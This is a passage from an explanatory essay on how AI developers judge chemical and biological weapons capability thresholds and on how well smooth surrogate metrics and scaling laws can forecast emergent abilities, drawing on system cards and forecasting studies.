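A developer must decide whether or not to release a model, so companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower threshold, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It defines the higher one, CB-2, as the ability to replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons.

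Neither definition puts a number on "meaningfully help" or "replace". Both are matters of degree, like the ability cut-offs discussed earlier, so Anthropic has to decide how much help is enough. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the higher threshold once referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that gives an expert team substantial help might meet the old wording and not the new one.

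Anthropic's judgements over 2026 were less definite than a yes or no suggests:

- In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for that release, adds that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
- In July, Anthropic said that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. That is a decision about how to act, and a developer can make it without being sure what the model can do.
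- In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held this view "with some uncertainty".
- In November, it again decided that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2.

The November decision rested partly on an exercise in which expert teams worked on demanding biological and chemical research problems with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the mixed results from the system card. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

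The time saved had grown by almost 80% since the earlier model, but the feasibility of the plans was still poor. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a rare expert, so low feasibility is a good reason to conclude that this one can't. But someone worried about experts working faster could be alarmed by the same exercise.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but objected to the method. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic gathers many measurements, sees them go up, and then makes a judgement without having said how high they would need to be to change its mind. Mowshowitz expects a step change in some future model, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back, and isn't convinced that these tests would reveal it in advance.

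The doubt is reasonable because MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the models' failures in exercises with people. The models lacked strategic judgement, didn't produce expert-level ideas, and gave poorly calibrated technical advice. If poor judgement is what limits a project, improvements in everything else will gradually raise most of the scores while the danger hardly changes. An improvement in judgement could then have a much larger effect, as improving the second stage did in the three-stage example.

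A partial-credit score can therefore fail to show that a model is close to a dangerous ability if averaging hides the stage that holds the model back. Testers can reduce this risk by reporting the weakest stage separately. They can also have an expert complete that stage and see whether the model can do the rest. If it can, the model lacks only that one skill, and an average of 3 out of 10 would understate the danger.

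### Acting before the answer is clear

Even a perfect test for CB-2 wouldn't settle when Anthropic should act. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability q, and that if it does, releasing it without safeguards would do expected harm H. Safeguards would prevent the harm and cost C. Adding them is worthwhile on average if qH is greater than C, so q must exceed C/H. If the harm is 200 times the cost, Anthropic should act once q exceeds 0.5%, long before anyone could say that the model probably has the ability.

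Anthropic followed roughly this reasoning in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons. Hong and colleagues later gave their participants models from the same series and found no significant increase in completions. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic didn't have the trial's results, and they don't exclude a substantial effect, especially for people with more skill than the average novice.

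For CB-2 in 2026, Anthropic again had doubts but concluded that its models fell below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, notes that the company still introduced protections against both kinds of risk with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though it judged that only the lower threshold applied. The post proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in developing a weapon. This would answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint if Anthropic fixed the levels before testing a model. The levels would also focus attention on the stages that limit a project rather than on the average.

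*Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 as putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The change suits evidence that comes in degrees, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether an overall assessment was sound than whether a company kept a promise to act at a stated score.

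Safeguards can also vary in strictness. Claude Fable 5 handed many biology questions to a less capable model, including harmless ones about lab results or symptoms. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter behind these hand-offs, which cut them by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer that can tighten and loosen safeguards like this can reasonably respond to weak evidence, because a false alarm does less harm and is easy to correct.

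Releasing a model's weights is different, because a developer can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded. UK AISI / CAISI first published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in the tests. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July, which left four days to add better safeguards. A government or developer that waits until a model first completes the whole task may find out too late to act. For such releases, the point at which to act should depend on how far previous models got, how quickly models are getting further, and how long safeguards take to build.

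## Whether smooth scores can forecast success

Safeguards that take months to build help only if someone can tell, months ahead, what the next model will be able to do. A partial-credit score could help if it predicts when models will be able to complete the whole task, even if the score is somewhat arbitrary and gives credit for work that nobody would pay for.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei accepted that a smooth surrogate metric would be "very significant" if it made a more important score predictable, but had seen no substantial evidence that any surrogate could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Wei and colleagues had found that loss improved in small models, but this hadn't helped them predict the scores of larger ones. On a task that involved writing words in a phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a sharp bend that would have been hard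 to predict.

Wei left open whether someone could use the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict a large model's loss, and then convert that loss into a success rate on exact match. If the loss keeps falling, success should come eventually, but nobody had studied how precisely one could predict when.

A participant in the online debate about the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the emergence of an ability really is a mirage if extrapolating a smooth surrogate can predict whether the ability will appear in a model still in training. A supporter of partial credit also valued being able to estimate how much scale a given level of performance requires before anyone has built a model that large.

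To apply the criterion fairly, the forecaster should choose the surrogate and the formula in advance, fit them to smaller models and compare the forecast with a larger model's result. Anyone who has already seen the results can find a measure that makes the curve straight. The smaller models should also be failing nearly all the time, because if they scored 50% and 55%, the forecaster could guess about 60% for the next model without a surrogate. Even then the answer is a matter of degree, since a forecast can be for a model twice as large as the existing ones or a thousand times as large, and can miss by two percentage points or by forty.

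### Two steps and their errors

Wei's question describes a forecast in two steps. First, a developer trains several small models, measures their loss on the task, and fits a curve such as

loss = cN^(−α) + L₀

where N is the number of parameters, c and α are positive constants, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Second, the developer plots the small models' success rates against their losses, fits another curve, often an S-shaped one, and reads off the success rate at the loss predicted for the large model.

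A small error in forecasting the loss can have little effect on the predicted success rate but lead to a large error in estimating how much computation a task requires. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and errors are independent, so that the success rate is exp(−50 × loss). If the developer forecasts a loss of 0.020 per token and the actual loss is 0.024, the model succeeds 30% of the time instead of 37%. If each doubling of computation cuts the loss by 5%, the developer would need about 12 times as much computation to reach 37%.

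The first step also depends on how well the developer trained the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. For each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose before training. When they used the best of 4 combinations per size, they could see no trend. With the best of 64, the trend was clear but extrapolated poorly. It extrapolated accurately only with the best of 256.

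Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random hyperparameter combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore hurts the smallest models most, which can make the loss seem to fall faster with scale than it does. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with thorough tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

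In the second step, the trouble is that models near zero reveal little about where the steep part of the curve begins. Suppose two small models have losses of 1.5 and 1.4, and solve one and three problems out of 200. Both of these curves fit:

success rate = 1/(1 + exp(10 × (loss − 1)))

success rate = 1/(1 + exp(6 × (loss − 0.67)))

At a loss of 1.4, the first curve predicts 3.6 successes on the test and the second predicts 2.5, so three successes would fit either curve. But at a loss of 0.8, the first predicts a success rate of 88% and the second predicts 31%.

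### Forecasting rare successes

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained the best-known early forecast. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated it to GPT-4. The smaller models used about a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which makes progress among weak models visible. This average improved smoothly as models grew, although they sometimes got worse at individual problems.

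OpenAI did not fully disclose its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried something similar and published their method, PassUntil. It overcomes the floor effect by sampling answers to a problem until one or two pass, then dividing the number of passes by the number of samples. If the second pass comes on sample 40,000, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. The software stops after about 100,000 samples, even if too few answers have passed.

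If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same rate as models grow, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

so the logarithm of −log(success rate) should form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of N. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, fitted this formula to those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted it both to the average over all problems and to each problem separately.

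| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the first row, where the second forecast was off by only 0.05% of the true value. In the last row it was off by 19%, which is still respectable for a task that researchers had cited as an example of emergence. That task, Emoji Movie, asks which film a string of emojis represents.

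However, Hu and colleagues extrapolated only a short distance. They scaled the training text along with the model, so the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much computation as the next largest. All the success rates were also below 7%, so the forecasts were not tested on the steep part of any curve.

OpenAI and Hu and colleagues both still scored each program as passing or failing its tests, and the success rate itself was smooth once they measured it finely enough. These forecasts therefore support the 2023 argument about small test sets much more than the argument for partial credit. Hu and colleagues reject the argument for partial credit because a smoother metric doesn't explain why exact match, the score people care about, rose sharply. They did use a surrogate for problems that small models almost never solved, estimating the success rate from the loss on a correct answer.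 They used easier problems to work out how the two were related.

PassUntil also revealed abilities that are hard to forecast. On five of eight tasks that required models to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, success rose faster than the formula predicts. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues call the faster growth "accelerated emergence". They prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't produce it if each step follows the formula. In such a chain, the easy steps improve quickly at first, but then the hardest step limits the model, so growth slows.

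Their alternative explanation is that a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and the one that is worse in small models improves faster as models grow. Suppose the first has a success rate of exp(−10N^(−0.1)) and the second exp(−40N^(−0.5)), with N in arbitrary units, and the model succeeds as often as the better of the two.

| N | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
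| 1 | 0.0045% | practically 0% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 28% |

A developer who tested models of size 1 and 10 would see only the first mechanism and predict a success rate of 0.67% for a model of size 1,000, when the true rate would be 28%. Measuring overall success more precisely wouldn't have helped. Hu and colleagues found that a formula with two mechanisms fits their data better, but adding adjustable numbers to a formula usually improves its fit. They also concede that their test of the idea is superficial.

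### When a wrong option rises faster

Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for PassUntil because even random guesses are often right. The probability that a model assigns to the right option is the obvious substitute, but it can fail to predict accuracy. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that accuracy depends on whether the right option is more probable than every wrong one, and the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale.

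In the following example, four successively larger models answer the same four-option question. The probabilities of the options don't add up to 1 because the models also give some probability to other text.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Log-likelihood | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −3.9 | 0.48 | Right |
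| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.025 | −2.3 | 0.71 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.025 | −0.9 | 0.56 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.24 | Right |

The log-likelihood improves with every model, partly because later models are more likely to choose one of the options at all. But between the first model and the second, the strongest wrong option gains more probability than the right one, so the answer changes from right to wrong. A developer who extrapolated the log-likelihood would forecast it well but still not know which models get the question right. The Brier score is no easier to forecast, because it also depends on the wrong options, and in this example it worsens before it improves.

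In their 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's score and the computation used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-likelihood of the right option. Converting log-likelihoods into probabilities did not change the ranking of models. But when they divided the probability of the right option by the total for all the options, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. That share hardly changed under the Brier score and fell further under accuracy.

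The last drop probably exaggerates the problem. Accuracy on one question is either 0 or 1, so its correlation with computation is limited even if progress is perfectly orderly. If a question flips from wrong to right and stays right, the correlation exceeds 0.75 only if the flip comes in the middle half of the models. This limit doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, since both of those scores are continuous.

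The result complicates the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear. Some of the same researchers have since found that a smooth score is not necessarily predictable. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude.

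### Forecasting the average score

A developer may not need to know which questions a model will get right. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, tried to forecast overall accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from training computation. They adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing and then fitted

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

where C is the amount of computation, and A and α differ between benchmarks. For example, if accuracy is 10% with one unit of computation and 20% with ten, the formula predicts 32% with a hundred.

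They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to those trained with less computation, and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at half a point, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

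Krajewski and colleagues then tested Wei's two-step method. Log-likelihood, loss and Brier score all tracked accuracy closely, and an S-shaped curve explained more than 95% of the variation. Yet forecasts that went from computation to log-likelihood and then to accuracy missed by about 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the direct formula (the paper gives two different averages for the latter). The two-step curves often fitted the models trained with less computation better but still extrapolated worse, which they attribute to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

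So the answer to Wei's question was a qualified yes, although the surrogate made the forecast worse. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least five percentage points above random guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. They were therefore forecasting the growth of abilities that had already appeared. A developer whose models all score at chance would have no usable data to fit the formula to.

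That condition helps explain why other researchers were more pessimistic. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related accuracy to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved along the simple curve that such forecasts assume. On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, went up and down, was very noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly improved.

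The 39% figure depends on one set of models and one kind of curve, so it isn't a general rate of predictability. Some of the irregular tasks might look orderly over a wider range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, models from a second study showed no trend because their losses were all similar, while the first study's more varied models did show one. Differences in set-up can also change the shape of a curve. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options.

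Even the choice of text for measuring loss can matter. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on one dataset seemed to learn to answer questions about a passage at a higher loss than models trained on another. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.

### Surrogates tied to the task

General loss may be a poor predictor because most of it has nothing to do with the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how well models predicted each token of worked solutions written by people or stronger models. It combined ten statistics, such as how often the next token was among a model's five most probable, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, producing 80 candidate proxies.

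For the forecast, they used versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in training. They used early versions to choose a surrogate for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then forecast the accuracy of the final version, which had about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation.

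The errors behind that average varied a good deal by benchmark. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the forecast based on the new surrogate was off by 0.3 points and the one based on the loss by 9.4. But on ARC Easy, a set of easier science questions, the surrogate forecast was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. The surrogates were the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. All ten forecasts were also for a single training run, so they don't show that the method can use small models to predict the success of large ones.

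Patel and colleagues have stronger evidence that surrogates can rank models. They tested 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. A combination of their surrogates, chosen using other benchmarks, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. They also used tiny models to compare 25 sets of training data. Their best surrogate picked the better of two datasets more than 85% of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the full-size model. Choosing as well from the small models' benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times more computation than using the surrogate. This gives a developer whose small models all fail a practical reason to use partial credit, even if it can't be used to predict how often the large model will succeed.

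Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of Wei's question for written answers in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They took 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and sampled many answers from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They then tried to predict the largest model's success rate in two main ways, from its training computation and from the probability it gave to reference solutions.

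On GSM8K, the fitted parameters relating reference probability to success hardly changed even when the fit included only models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the largest. The parameters of the formula based on compute became stable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the largest model's compute. The probability of a reference solution can therefore be a good predictor of success, even though it has the same faults as log-likelihood as a measure of ability.

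However, the stable relation covers only the second step. The formula's input is the probability that the large model assigns to the reference solutions, so a developer would have to forecast that probability before training. The resulting prediction was also not clearly more accurate, as the various methods performed about equally well. For the formula based on computation, the error in −log(success rate) levelled off at around 10%. If the true success rate were 5%, an error of that size would mean a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%.

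### The same perplexity, different abilities

Any forecast from general loss assumes that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found an exception. They took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on hardly any Basque, and trained one copy on Basque text alone and another on Basque mixed with 20% English. The two copies predicted Basque text almost equally well, with perplexities of 2.79 and 2.82. But on multiple-choice questions in Basque, the copy trained only on Basque scored 35.2% and the other scored 42.5%.

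The copy without English had partly lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. One test used no language and required models to infer a rule from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. The copy without English scored 29.4%, and the other copy scored 47.8%. In all six comparisons that Elhady and colleagues ran, which covered Basque, Arabic and Indonesian, adding English improved accuracy on the questions, but it improved perplexity in only half of them. The accuracy gain was sometimes small. It was less than one percentage point for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that already knew more Basque.

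With the smaller Llama 2 7B, accuracy in Basque jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the data included English, but never rose sharply when it didn't. The two models' perplexity curves on Basque text looked much the same throughout, so they gave no reason to expect the jump in one model and not the other.

Elhady and colleagues also measured a more specific surrogate, perplexity on the answers to the multiple-choice questions. In the model without English, it rose sharply within the first few steps, long before the two models' accuracies diverged. The failure therefore came from the choice of text, and a developer who had measured perplexity on the task itself would have seen the damage early.

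The exception is also limited, because the two copies had different training data. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities when trained on the same data. That allows forecasts within one series of models, but it is less help to an outsider comparing models from different companies.

### How far the 2023 question has an answer

Developers can now predict average accuracy on many benchmarks of short questions to within a few percentage points for models that use several times as much computation as those already tested. This works if the training data and methods stay fixed and the tested models already score above chance. By the criterion from the 2023 debate, a steep rise in such a score is therefore no longer very surprising. But the best forecasts of this kind often use earlier success rates, as METR's trend in time horizons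 does, and rely little on partial credit.

The evidence is thinner for mathematics problems and short programs that small models almost never solve. Repeated sampling can reveal success rates far below 1%, and the probability a model assigns to a reference solution is a promising substitute measure. But the tests used models that are small by today's standards, and most of the forecasts extrapolated only a short way. Another approach, described by Berti and colleagues, forecasts an ability from simpler tasks that small models can already do. Emergent abilities were harder to predict this way than others, though not entirely unpredictable.

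Changes in training are a more serious obstacle to forecasting than the distance extrapolated. The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to predict single-attempt success on GSM8K from computation levels off at about 14%. Krajewski and colleagues found that their largest models, which had mathematics in their training data, solved well over half of the GSM8K problems. When they trained models on web text alone, scores in mathematics and programming stayed at chance. A formula fitted to models trained one way can therefore be accurate for larger models trained the same way but useless for the next generation if its developers have found better data.

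Companies also train their models after this first stage, for example to follow instructions, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that this later training can reshape the curves. Patel and colleagues extrapolated their surrogates over the later training of one model, but only to about twice as much training.

None of these studies solved Wei's hardest case, which is to forecast the scale at which a larger model will begin to succeed at a task that smaller models all fail, even after many thousands of attempts. Nor did any of them test long tasks for AI agents, where each attempt is expensive and there may be no reference solution to measure against. Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers are of this kind, so for now researchers can use a smooth score to see that models are getting closer to success, but not to predict reliably when they will succeed.
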